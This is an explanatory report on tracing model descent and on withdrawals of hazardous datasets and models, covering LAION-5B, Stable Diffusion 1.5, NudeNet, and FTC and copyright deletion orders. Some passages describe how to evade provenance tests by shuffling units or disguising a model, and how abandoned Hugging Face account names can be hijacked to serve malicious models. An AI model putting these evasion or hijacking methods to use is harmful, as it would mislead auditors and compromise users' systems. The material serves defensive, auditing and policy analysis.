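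A similarity score needs a cut-off, and a badly chosen one will lead to false accusations. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem for models with the same design. Their test calculates how unlikely the similarity between two models would be if they were independent, meaning that their training began from separate sets of random weights.

The calculation uses the fact that the hidden units in a layer, the small elements that do its computing, have no natural order. Shuffling them, along with their connections, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. If two models are independent, a shuffled copy of the first should be as similar to the second as the original is. If one descends from the other, their units still line up, and shuffling destroys the match. A tester makes T shuffled copies and calculates:

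p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the original) / (T + 1)

If all 99 shuffled copies are less similar than the original, p is 0.01. An independent pair would produce a p-value that low only 1 per cent of the time, whatever data the developers used. Zhu and colleagues devised a faster version that gives much smaller p-values without making so many copies.

Among all 210 pairs of 21 models with the design of Meta's Llama 2, the test identified all 69 related pairs. It even worked on Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5 per cent of Llama 2's original training. Heavy retraining alone is therefore unlikely to prevent this test from detecting a model's descent.

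A host scanning many models would need a very strict cut-off. At p = 0.01, comparing one flagged parent with a million unrelated models of the same design would produce about 10,000 false matches. A cut-off of one in a billion would almost eliminate them, and it could still catch most related models, because Zhu and colleagues report extremely small p-values for related pairs.

Shuffling the units after fine-tuning defeats this test, as it does some of modelDNA's measures. A second test by Zhu and colleagues first matches corresponding units, so it works despite shuffling and differences in design. It can also identify the parts that two models share, and it found which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. It still worked after the researchers retrained whole layers from scratch. Its results on 141 independent pairs behaved like proper probabilities, but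 this is not mathematically guaranteed.

Both tests classify a distilled student model as independent of its teacher if the two started from different random weights. They also classify two models as independent if different developers trained them from scratch on the same flagged dataset. Comparing weights can therefore extend a family tree of models, but it can't establish which datasets the models were trained on.

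### Tests that use only a model's answers

Many companies offer a model as an online service and keep its weights private. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test such models by comparing their answers. They send the same short random prompts to the suspect and to its possible parent, and count how often both produce the same next token:

similarity = prompts with the same next token / all prompts

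They then compare the suspect with several unrelated models, known as controls, in the same way. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control, they conclude that it is a derivative. For example, if it agrees with the possible parent on 60 per cent of prompts and with the closest control on 35 per cent, chance is an unlikely explanation, provided they tested enough prompts.

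Across more than 600 models with up to four billion weights, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the true parent–child pairs, and 90 to 95 per cent of the pairs it reported were correct. This precision depends on the share of tested models that are related. For example, a hypothetical test might find 85 per cent of descendants and wrongly flag 7 per cent of unrelated models. If half the models are descendants, 92 per cent of its flags are correct, but if only one in a hundred is, just 11 per cent are. A host that scans a whole platform for one parent's descendants is much closer to the second case.

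Heavy fine-tuning can make a derivative behave too differently for the test to recognise. Unrelated models trained on similar data can also agree often enough for the test to link them wrongly, and badly chosen controls make this error more likely. Nikolić and colleagues assume that nobody is trying to fool the test, as does *Stemma* (2026), which describes another test based on a suspect model's answers. That test also requires access to the source model's scores for each possible next token, so it suits a developer looking for copies of its own model better than an outsider.

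A behavioural test might detect distillation, because a student model imitates its teacher's answers. But Nikolić and colleagues designed their test for lighter changes such as fine-tuning, and their figures don't measure how well it would detect a student. Even a strong resemblance between two models could come from shared training data rather than distillation.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents methods that control the false positive rate exactly without access to the suspect model's weights. The methods can also work from text alone, attributing it to a particular model or its derivatives. This could help identify the source of a synthetic dataset whose publisher hasn't named the model that generated it.

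| Test | What the tester needs | Reported results | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| modelDNA (Bin Adil and Aamir) | Samples of both models' weights | 13 of 13 parents found; no false matches in 107 pairs | Distillation, added layers, deliberate rearrangement |
| Exact independence test (Zhu and colleagues) | All weights; same design | All 69 related pairs found among 210 | Distillation, shuffled units, different designs |
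| Second independence test (Zhu and colleagues) | All weights; designs may differ | Separated related pairs from 141 independent ones | Distillation; no guaranteed error rate |
| Answer comparison (Nikolić and colleagues) | Answers to prompts, and suitable controls | 90–95% precision; 80–90% of related pairs found | Heavy fine-tuning, similar training data, deliberate disguise |

### From descent to an inherited hazard

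Even when descent is certain, it may be weak evidence that the hazard was passed on. PLIP undoubtedly used 32,000 images from LAION-5B, and Wang and colleagues warn that abuse images may have been among them. Suppose that 5,000 of LAION-5B's five billion links led to such images, many more than the hundreds then known. A random selection of 32,000 links would have about a 3 per cent chance of including even one. PLIP's makers were presumably looking for pathology images, which should make the chance smaller still. Checking the 32,000 images would be far more informative than the lineage record.

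Descent may matter more for PLIP's other problem, which is that Twitter changed its rules on using data after PLIP's makers had collected theirs. As with other complaints about how a developer obtained data, the main factual question is whether the later model was built from that data. Whether the legal fault then passes to the later model is a separate question, and Wang and colleagues report that lawyers and regulators disagree on it.

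A finding of independence doesn't clear a model either, because a student can be independent of its teacher by Zhu and colleagues' definition and still have learned something harmful from the teacher's outputs. But weight tests can detect whether a student and teacher share a base model, the condition under which subliminal learning has occurred most consistently.

CNIL's Genmod traces descent by finding a model's relatives. A separate CNIL project on inherited data, described in *PANAME* (2025), is a partnership with other French bodies to build a tool for testing whether a model reveals personal data from its training.

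A host can combine the two kinds of evidence by multiplying the chance that a model descends from the flagged parent by the chance that a descendant carries the hazard. In the earlier invented example, 5 per cent of the flagged parent's derivatives carried the hazard. When leaving a hazardous derivative available did 100 times as much harm as withdrawing a derivative, withdrawal without testing was best if the chance of hazard was above 3.9 per cent. Suppose a broad scan labels a model as a descendant, and such labels are right 11 per cent of the time. If unrelated models don't carry the hazard, this model has about a 0.55 per cent chance of carrying it, so the host should test it before deciding. If a model's maker openly names the flagged parent, the chance is 5 per cent, and the host would withdraw the model without testing.

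That would punish makers for keeping honest records. Where weights are available, a host could reduce the unfairness by comparing the weights for each match from the scan. If the comparison confirms descent, the undeclared derivative has about the same 5 per cent chance as the declared one, and the host can treat them alike.

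## Case reports of withdrawals and what they cost users

The earlier example counted every withdrawn derivative as a loss of one unit. Real withdrawals give a better idea of what users lose, how long they go without it, and how much of the hazard disappears. LAION-5B, the list of image links used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, is the case with the most evidence.

### LAION-5B and the models trained on it

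In September 2023 David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, began checking LAION-5B for abuse imagery after an outside tip. Most American researchers cannot legally view such images, so Thiel's team never downloaded any. It sent links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares pictures with known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity that can view the material, then checked the matches. The team also searched the dataset for pictures that resembled the confirmed ones and put those links through the same checks. Thiel published the results on 20 December in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023), the team found 3,226 suspected items, of which outside bodies confirmed 1,008.

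Thiel considered this an undercount. About 30 per cent of the links the team checked were already dead, and in an interview with Hendrix, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023), Thiel guessed that the true number could be two to five times as high. A dead link can't lead anyone to an abuse image today, but somebody who trained a model in 2022 may have downloaded the image while the link still worked. Models trained on a dataset earlier may therefore have used abuse images even if the dataset passes a check now.

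LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, learned of the study from a journalist the day before publication. LAION (2024) recounts that on 19 December it took down every copy of LAION-5B and every derived dataset that it could reach, and urged users to delete their copies or remove the suspect links. It also took down LAION-400M, an older and smaller dataset, as a precaution. LAION called the takedown temporary. This quarantine lasted more than eight months and covered derived datasets without anyone examining them one by one. Copies that others had made stayed in circulation, some on Hugging Face.

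The Stanford report also advised anyone with training sets built from LAION-5B to "delete them or work with intermediaries to clean the material", as quoted in PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos*. It recommended ending distribution of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 where feasible, unless someone had added safety measures. Thiel thought there were probably thousands of such models. This advice is closer to a rebuttable presumption of removal than to a rule that every derivative must go, since a maker who adds safeguards can keep a model up, though somebody would have to judge whether the safeguards work.

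The main objection to the models is what they can generate. According to the report, the abuse images may not have changed the models' output drastically, because a model that has learned from adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children can combine the two. The abuse images probably still had some influence, according to the same report, and repeated copies of one image could reinforce the likeness of a particular victim. Deleting the illegal links repairs the dataset, but a model trained on the repaired version could still combine the two kinds of picture. Flagging only models built from LAION-5B would also miss any model that learned the same combination from other data.

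At the end of December 2023, Thiel believed that most of the harm came from trained models but knew of no host that had removed one.

#### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face until August 2024. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that its writers had asked Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, why they still offered the model. Hugging Face didn't answer directly, and the model's page disappeared soon afterwards. The company said it hadn't removed the page and suggested asking Runway, the model's publisher, which didn't reply. The writers believe their questions prompted the removal, but neither company confirmed this. People who had built on the model therefore had no official explanation to apply to their own derivatives.

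Users had downloaded the model more than six million times in the month before its withdrawal. Civitai kept the model and hundreds of its derivatives. It said it didn't know what data had gone into the model and would act only on evidence of misuse.

The writers wanted a much wider rule, under which hosts would remove every model known to have learned from abuse imagery or able to produce it, and would allow back only versions rebuilt without that data. They also state that every model trained on LAION-5B learned from abuse images, but that doesn't follow for models trained on small subsets, such as the 32,000 pictures PLIP's makers used.

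#### What stopped working

Many programs fetch a model from Hugging Face by name when they start, and some failed when Runway's page disappeared. One error log on Hugging Face shows an app stopping because its code requested the model at Runway's old address, and another records a failed request for the same address. Deleting a parent model can also disable complete fine-tuned models, which don't need its weights, because the programs that load them may look up settings on the parent's page.

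The repair was easy for anyone who knew what had happened. In *Change model repo id*, a Hugging Face employee, hysts, replaced Runway's address with a mirror's in one app's code. But in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, aki0327, a user who wanted to train a personal version, mistook the missing page for a licence problem and asked for access. Another user pointed to a mirror "with the same content".

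That mirror was up by 7 September 2024. An early copy of its page, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, lists 3.77 million downloads for the main model, and a later copy on Hugging Face lists 2.36 million. A running total can't fall, so these figures must cover a recent period. If that period is a month, this mirror alone had at some point replaced more than half of the original's six million monthly downloads. Cloudflare's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-img2img* lists a variant that the company runs for customers on its own computers.

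Most of the breakages were short, at least for software that somebody still maintained. An app that its maker no longer maintains may never work again, and nobody has counted such apps. Flags aren't the only cause of these failures. Stable Diffusion 2 later disappeared from Hugging Face for no clear reason, and xzhang14, a learner on an online course, reported in *Repository Not Found for url* that an optional exercise no longer ran.

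#### The cleaned dataset

LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had supplied more than 16 million digital fingerprints of known abuse images and links, and Thiel had supplied about 3,000. LAION compared them with fingerprints it had computed for the dataset in 2023, so nobody had to open a suspect link. It removed 2,236 of about 5.8 billion links, or roughly one in 2.6 million.

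It also removed a much larger group of images that had suspicious captions and that a classifier had rated very likely to be unsafe. One version of the new dataset omits about 65 million links in total. A stricter version omits 176 million, including most of the pornography. Because of the extra removals, comparing the old and new lists doesn't reveal which links lead to abuse images.

Even the less heavily filtered version of LAION's dataset lost around 29,000 other links for each of the 2,236 flagged ones. Some of these may have led to uncatalogued abuse images, so not all of the extra removals were necessarily over-blocking. The removed links made up 1.1 per cent of the dataset, and LAION considers the loss too small to affect the dataset's use in research.

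LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, but it is one only for images that LAION's partners had on record by July 2024, so it does not necessarily contradict Thiel's guess. Most of the comparison with those records relied on exact fingerprints, which miss an image if anyone has altered it even slightly.

#### Subsets and siblings

LAION urged everyone to move to the new version, but old subsets remained popular. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) report in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that researchers widely use a subset of about 625,000 highly rated images to fine-tune models, test new methods and build further datasets. It is unclear how many of these researchers have a cleaned copy. A random selection of that size would have about a one-in-five chance of including at least one of the 2,236 links. The subset isn't random, so the real chance could be higher or lower, but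 anyone with a copy can find out by checking its links against LAION's new list.

The takedown of LAION-5B did not affect CommonPool, a follow-up dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025) notes that the two overlap substantially because both draw on the same archive of the web. CommonPool was not built from LAION-5B, however, so a search for datasets derived from LAION-5B would miss it. Users had downloaded CommonPool and related datasets 2.2 million times, including half a million times in October 2024. CommonPool's makers filtered out images that software identified as sexual, so it may contain few or none of the flagged links.

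Hong and colleagues argue that acting on a widely used dataset may work better than dealing with each model in turn. This is plausible for future models, since everyone who later downloads the dataset gets the corrected version, but correcting the dataset does not change models that already exist.

The case may also have made it harder to trace which models were built from which datasets. Stability AI, which funded LAION-5B, named LAION's datasets when it described early versions of Stable Diffusion. It described the training data for a 2024 model only as "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". Taylor and colleagues suggest that growing scrutiny of LAION and of AI developers may explain such secrecy. That scrutiny included copyright lawsuits, so the takedown can't be the only cause. Thiel could study Stable Diffusion's training data only because its developers had said what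 it was.

### NudeNet

NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites that researchers use to develop software that detects nudity. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) announced that it had found nearly 680 images in the dataset that were known or suspected abuse material or otherwise harmful images of minors. This is about one image in a thousand, over two thousand times the rate of matching links in LAION-5B, although C3P counted a broader range of images. More than 120 of the images showed known victims, according to C3P's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. The dataset had been on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, since June 2019. The identified images are no longer available there after C3P sent a removal notice.

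C3P found more than 250 academic works that had cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it reviewed, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier, so more of them used a trained model than the data. Papers that used MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal followed a similar pattern.

Extending the removal to the classifier would be harder to justify than removing an image generator. The classifier labels pictures but can't produce them, and moderators need this kind of software to find harmful material. Victims may still object to anyone using images of their abuse to build a tool, and no test of the tool's output could address that objection. C3P recommends checking datasets, making illegal images easy to report, and reviewing research proposals more closely, and its recommendations don't include withdrawing the classifier.

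#### A developer's suspended account

C3P investigated NudeNet because of a tip from Mark Russo, an independent developer building an app to detect nudity on the user's own device. Russo unpacked the dataset into Google Drive to test the app on it, according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*. Google suspended Russo's account over abuse imagery, and on 31 July 2025 Russo lost access to 14 years of email and to the services that ran Russo's apps and their advertising. Russo explained where the images had come from, but Google rejected two appeals. It restored the account only after the reporter asked about the case, and admitted that its review should have recognised the upload as "non-malicious".

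Google correctly detected abuse material in the files but misjudged the person who held them. It uses trained specialists as well as automated technology to identify such material, so having people involved is not enough to prevent this kind of error.

Russo's suspension came before C3P had flagged NudeNet, so the dataset's withdrawal didn't cause it. An earlier public flag would probably have prevented the suspension. Taking a dataset down doesn't protect people who already have copies. Others who downloaded NudeNet over the preceding six years may still have it in cloud storage, and they face the same risk unless somebody warns them.

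### When strangers can claim a deleted name

Removing a model can also create a hazard. Programs request models from Hugging Face by the publisher's account name followed by the model's name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that after a publisher deleted its account, anyone could register the old account name and upload a different model under the old model's name. Any program that still used the old names would then download the new account owner's files.

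Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated the problem on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both services offered models whose publishers no longer existed on Hugging Face. For each test, the researchers registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model with hidden code, and gained access to the computing environment that ran it. They then removed the code. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names a stranger could claim. Their findings show that an attack was possible, but don't establish whether criminals had carried one out.

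When a publisher deletes its account, programs that keep working can be more dangerous than programs that break. If the publisher hasn't moved its models, programs that need them fail, and somebody has a reason to investigate. If it first transfers a model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name. But if the publisher then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirection stops and programs start fetching the stranger's model, which their users may not notice.

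Saraf and Balassiano told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models with missing publishers and stops its customers from deploying them. Developers can protect themselves by naming the exact version they want or by keeping their own copy of the model. A drawback of a private copy is that it will keep working even if the publisher later withdraws the model for a good reason.

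A host could avoid most of this risk by never releasing the names of deleted accounts. Removing a single flagged model doesn't free the account name if the publisher keeps the account. The host could also leave a notice at the old address, which would have kept one user from mistaking Runway's missing page for a licensing problem.

### Documented and predicted costs

The costs to users fall into four groups. In each of them, the documented part is smaller than what people fear or claim.

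| Cost | Documented | Predicted or uncounted |
|---|---|---|
| Broken software | Apps and a course exercise failed; researchers took over abandoned names (Saraf and Balassiano) | The number of apps that never recovered; criminal use of abandoned names |
| Lost reproducibility | LAION-5B had no official version for over eight months, and the new one differs from the old (LAION) | Studies that researchers gave up or could not repeat |
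| Repeated training | One user could not begin training until someone suggested a mirror (aki0327) | Rebuilding a parent model on cleaned data, then its derivatives |
| Wrongful sanctions | One developer lost access to a Google account for months (404 Media) | Sanctions against other people with copies of flagged data |

Reproducibility is LAION's main argument for keeping such datasets available. Companies such as OpenAI and Google do not publish the data behind their best-known models, whereas LAION-5B allowed outsiders to repeat large experiments from scratch. But dead links had already made exact repetition impossible. Thiel's figure of 30 per cent for dead links comes from links that the team thought suspicious, so the share for the whole dataset may differ. If it was close to that, images downloaded in late 2023 formed a noticeably different collection from those downloaded in 2022.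 In that case, omitting a further 1 to 3 per cent would matter much less.

Retraining is potentially the most expensive of the four, but none of these reports describes anyone who had to do it. The demand in IEEE Spectrum that hosts accept only rebuilt models would make it necessary. If Stable Diffusion 1.5 were rebuilt, the makers of existing adapters would have to retrain them too, because the adapters fit the old weights. Leaving out only the 2,236 links would achieve little, since the new model could still combine what it had learned about pornography with what it had learned about children. The new training data would have to omit one of the two. Stability AI says it used filtered data for its later models.

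### The harm on the other side

The documented losses to users are far too small to justify leaving links to abuse images online. As long as the links work, someone may view or share the images again, and victims have to live with knowing that. LAION's users waited eight months and then got back nearly 99 per cent of the dataset. They could have had it sooner if Stanford and LAION had worked together before publication, as LAION wanted, but that would justify cleaning the dataset faster and not keeping the original online.

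Image generators do a different, continuing harm. The Internet Watch Foundation examined more than 11,000 AI-generated images that users of one dark-web forum had posted in a month, and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal, according to IEEE Spectrum. Thiel knew of at least five recent cases in which people had apparently used derivatives of Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of schoolchildren. A Partnership on AI (2024) case study of the child-safety organisation Thorn, published in November, three months after Runway's page disappeared, reports that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular means of making abuse images in dark-web communities.

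Offenders mostly used versions of the model further trained on adult pornography, sometimes with adapters trained on abuse images. This suggests that some derivatives are much more dangerous than others, and that a host could start by removing versions trained to produce explicit images. Those versions remain available if the host removes only the original model's page.

The removal of Runway's page is also weak evidence that withdrawing a popular model disrupts users little. Most users could switch to a mirror, but offenders could do so just as easily. A withdrawal that covered the mirrors, Civitai and thousands of derivatives would prevent more harm but also break more legitimate projects. Nobody has tried one on that scale, so both the disruption and the benefits remain predictions. Thiel thought models based on version 1.5 had been "a pretty clear net negative", but there is no count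 of how many of the six million monthly downloads served legitimate work.

Hosts sometimes remove individual derivatives, but not consistently. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Hugging Face removed one derivative marketed for cyberattacks while similar ones stayed up.

The closest thing to a large-scale test of removal came in 2025, when Civitai changed its rules and deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how a reporter used researchers' records of the deleted models to find re-uploaded copies. If there were about 5,000 copies, as the headline suggests, around a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face. More may have reappeared elsewhere, and private copies can't be counted. Removal still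 worked much better than it did for Stable Diffusion 1.5, probably because few people had a reason to preserve any one of these models, while millions were using Stable Diffusion.

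## US orders to delete models, and the dispute over proportion

LAION and Runway took material down voluntarily. But since 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has ordered several companies to destroy models because of the data used to build them. Its orders usually cover any model to which unlawful data contributed at all. This is blanket propagation, but only within the company that the order names.

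### From Cambridge Analytica to Rite Aid

In September 2019 the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent. Rohit Chopra, one of the agency's commissioners, dissented, partly because Google kept a prediction algorithm that the data had made more valuable. The agency changed course later that year in its case against Cambridge Analytica, as Wilf-Townsend (2025) recounts in *The Deletion Remedy*. The political consultancy had harvested Facebook users' personal data and trained algorithms on it to target advertisements. The final order required the company to delete the data and any work product, including algorithms, that "originated, in whole or in part" from it. Cambridge Analytica had shut down in 2018, so the order mattered mainly as a precedent.

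Everalbum ran a photo storage app and trained face recognition software on its users' pictures. The FTC alleged that it had misled users about their control over this and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The 2021 order covered any models "developed in whole or in part using" its users' information. Everalbum had mixed its users' faces with public datasets, but the order applied regardless of the proportions.

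Another commissioner, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, justified the remedy by saying that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data "or any algorithm developed using it" (quoted by the law firm Mintz, 2024). The agency used similar language against the company formerly called Weight Watchers in 2022, the school software firm Edmodo in 2023 and several companies that traded in location data. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) counts at least nine such settlements after Cambridge Analytica.

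The orders varied. Ring, which makes doorbell cameras, was ordered in 2023 to delete models built from its staff's review of customers' videos "unless such deletion is technically infeasible". In a case the same year over children's voice recordings, Amazon could keep the models it had already trained but could no longer use recordings due for deletion to build or improve models.

The case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which began in December 2023, extended the remedy to the way a company used a system. Earlier cases had mostly concerned how a company obtained or kept data. Rite Aid's alleged offence was using a face recognition system, supplied by another company, that wrongly identified customers as criminals. The order of February 2024 required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected for the system and any models derived from them "in whole or in part". It also extended the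 remedy beyond Rite Aid itself, by requiring the company to ask third parties that had received the data to do the same.

That last requirement extends the remedy beyond the accused company, but only as a request, because the recipients were not parties to the case. Lee points out that the models built from Rite Aid's images may also be different from the one that misidentified people. Rite Aid could therefore have fully obeyed the order while its supplier kept offering the faulty model to other shops.

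When Wilf-Townsend wrote in 2025, no court had ruled on whether the FTC may order model deletion, because no company had challenged it. No statute mentioned the remedy. The agency relies on general powers to seek injunctions, and in 2021 the Supreme Court held that one of those powers doesn't let it recover money a company has already made. Wilf-Townsend thinks the FTC can still seek deletion after that ruling because deletion prevents future use of a model rather than collecting past gains.

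### OkCupid and Clarifai

In 2014 Matthew Zeiler, the founder of the face recognition company Clarifai, asked the dating service OkCupid, whose founders had invested in his company, for user data. According to the FTC, OkCupid handed over nearly three million users' photos, along with their location and other information, although its privacy policy ruled this out. It set no formal limits on how the recipient could use them. The FTC's announcement doesn't name the recipient, but Inside Privacy's *FTC Alleges OkCupid Data Sharing Amounted to a Deceptive Practice* identifies it as Clarifai.

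The FTC announced a settlement with OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas on 30 March 2026. Its *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars the two companies from misrepresenting how they handle personal information, requires them to keep records and report on compliance, and lasts for 20 years. It doesn't require anyone to delete photos or models, and Clarifai is not a party to it.

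Clarifai says it deleted the models anyway. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that the company certified the photos' deletion to the FTC on 7 April. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos and had not shared the data with third parties. Some accounts wrongly say that the models' deletion was ordered. Echo Group's *Dating Apps Trust Broken*, for example, calls the case algorithmic disgorgement and states that Clarifai "was required to delete" the models.

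No order covers Clarifai, so nobody has a court-backed right to check its statement or to ask what it did with the models before deleting them. It had received the photos about twelve years earlier and did not say how long it had used the models. It is unknown whether customers or partners still have models derived from the deleted ones.

The case also fits a change in the agency's policy. Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference on the day of the announcement that people regard deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures". He added that all options remained available but that a remedy has to solve the problem. The agency's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require deletion either. As of March 2026, then, the FTC had not renounced model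 deletion but was no longer using it routinely.

It is odd that the agency did not require model deletion in the OkCupid case. The complaint concerned a transfer of photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company, and models trained on those photos were the most likely lasting result. A ban on future misstatements by OkCupid does nothing about those models. If Clarifai had refused to delete them, the settlement would have given the agency no way to force it to.

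### What copyright claimants ask courts to destroy

Other claimants have also sought model deletion. Texas did so when it sued Meta over biometric data. By February 2024, 4 of 16 copyright complaints against generative AI developers had asked courts to destroy models, according to a count that Wilf-Townsend cites. The best known is the *New York Times* suit against OpenAI, which seeks the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that include the newspaper's articles.

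These claimants rely on a section of the US Copyright Act that lets a court order the destruction of unlawful copies and of articles "by means of which" people can make more of them. The section was written for things like printing plates and moulds, and a model arguably qualifies if it can reproduce a protected work. Whether a model can do so may depend on how someone tests it, since Liu and colleagues found with Llama that memorised text can stay hidden until further fine-tuning.

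Even if a model qualifies, the court doesn't have to order its destruction. Judges consider the usual four questions for a permanent injunction: whether the claimant has suffered irreparable harm, whether money would be inadequate, which side would suffer more, and what the public interest requires.

#### The Anthropic settlement

The authors who sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, got a large payment but no deletion of models. In 2025 the judge ruled that training on books was fair use but did not excuse keeping a permanent library of pirated copies. The parties then proposed a settlement of $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. As filed that September, it required Anthropic to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies made from those files, but not its models.

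The judge asked why nothing in this limited remedy obliged Anthropic to delete copies downloaded from Books3, another collection of pirated books, according to *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026). If Anthropic had to delete only copies from two named sources, it could comply and still hold the same book from a third.

Leaving the models alone makes sense if the wrong was acquiring and keeping the files. It is less satisfying if the pirated copies gave the company a head start over rivals that paid for theirs, although paying $1.5 billion presumably removes much of that advantage.

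#### Following a dataset into its descendants

Some authors have sued companies that may never have taken books directly from a pirate library. In December 2025 Elizabeth Lyon, a writer of guides for authors, brought a proposed class action against Adobe over SlimLM, a family of small language models. Adobe had trained them on SlimPajama, a public dataset that the chip company Cerebras made from an earlier one, RedPajama, which included Books3. Lyon alleges that her books reached Adobe's models through these datasets. Other authors made similar claims about RedPajama against Apple and Salesforce the same year.

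Lineage gives such a claimant good reason to check a derived dataset for a particular book, but it doesn't prove the book is there. Cerebras made SlimPajama by removing duplicates and low-quality text from RedPajama, cutting it from about 1.2 trillion tokens to 627 billion, and a given book may have been removed in the process. Anyone with a copy of SlimPajama can search it for passages from the book, which is much easier than arguing about what the model retains.

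If the dataset contains the book, ordinary copyright law can deal with the case. Adobe would have copied the book when it copied the dataset, whether or not it knew, and the main dispute would be over fair use and the remedy. A developer at the end of a long chain of datasets may have relied on a dataset publisher's description. That seems a good reason to hesitate before destroying its model, but not to let it keep using an author's work without paying.

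### The "no bad bytes" objection

Wilf-Townsend wants courts to keep the option of ordering model deletion. A model can still reveal personal data, or draw unwelcome inferences from what it learned, after the dataset is deleted. An order to delete only the data also does little to deter a company from breaking the law to build a model, because the company keeps the model. Regulators could impose a fine large enough to deter it, but they would have to work out the amount, and the company could still use the model afterwards.

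The objection is to the words "in whole or in part", which create what Wilf-Townsend calls a "no bad bytes" rule. By one report, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009 per cent of that. Without them the model might write worse essays about *Hamlet*, but it would probably translate and write software just as well. Shakespeare is out of copyright, but if including his works had been unlawful, the FTC's wording would require destroying the whole model, as it would for a single 500-word blog post included unlawfully.

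In traditional disgorgement, by contrast, a court tries to take away the profit that came from the wrong, and the claimant has to offer at least a reasonable estimate of it. Model deletion happened to give a similar result in the early FTC cases, because most of the value of Cambridge Analytica's and Everalbum's models probably came from the data at issue. It gives a very different result for a general-purpose model trained on much of the web.

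A remedy that ignores proportion also distorts lawsuits. If any claimant with one unlawfully copied article can threaten a company's main product, the company will settle for an amount that reflects the model's value rather than the harm to the claimant. A public agency may take this into account when choosing its cases, but a private claimant has no reason to.

#### The proposed test

A court following Wilf-Townsend's proposal would first roughly estimate the model's value and how much of that value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion would usually be appropriate. If not, the court could still order deletion but would have to weigh the developer's culpability, the hardship on each side and the alternatives.

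A developer that ignored repeated warnings is more culpable than one that relied on a supplier's assurances. When courts compare hardships, they include those of the public and other businesses that use the model. Wilf-Townsend draws an analogy to cases where someone mistakenly built partly on a neighbour's land. Courts have usually let the building stand, with payment, if the intrusion was small, removal would be very expensive and the builder didn't know about the intrusion. Otherwise, they often order removal, because the builder is still in the wrong.

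The parallel is useful, but a model, unlike a building fixed in place, can do new harm every day. Wilf-Townsend allows for this: if users can extract private information from a model, the claimant's hardship may justify deletion even though that information was a tiny part of the training data and added almost nothing to the model's value.

Before going that far, the court would consider whether the developer could filter the model's output, fine-tune it again or apply machine unlearning. It might also set a fee for each output that closely resembles the claimant's work, although someone would have to decide what counts as a close resemblance. None of these options works perfectly. Filters are most promising when people can use the model only through the developer's service. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can run the model without the filter and may be able to undo the fine-tuning.

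Deletion has the same weakness with downloadable models, since an order against Meta would not reach the millions of copies of Llama that others hold. Wilf-Townsend sees an argument against deletion in such cases, because it would achieve less for the claimant, and an argument for it, because a developer shouldn't benefit from having made the harm harder to undo. Awarding damages avoids this dilemma better than either deleting the developer's own copy or letting the developer keep it.

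Estimating value is hardest for fine-tuned models. Suppose a company fine-tunes a lawful general model on a small set of stolen medical records. The records are a negligible share of the finished model's training text but may be the only reason anyone buys it. The company could keep the model if the test were the records' share of tokens, but would have to delete it if the test were what buyers pay for. The second test is better, and under it the company would lose only the fine-tuned version and could go back to the general one.

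### Deletion that falls on the wrong company

Wilf-Townsend mostly compares a developer with a claimant. Lee is more concerned with the other parties, since different companies often supply the data, the model and the product that uses it. Deleting a model can therefore burden companies that did nothing wrong while barely affecting the one at fault.

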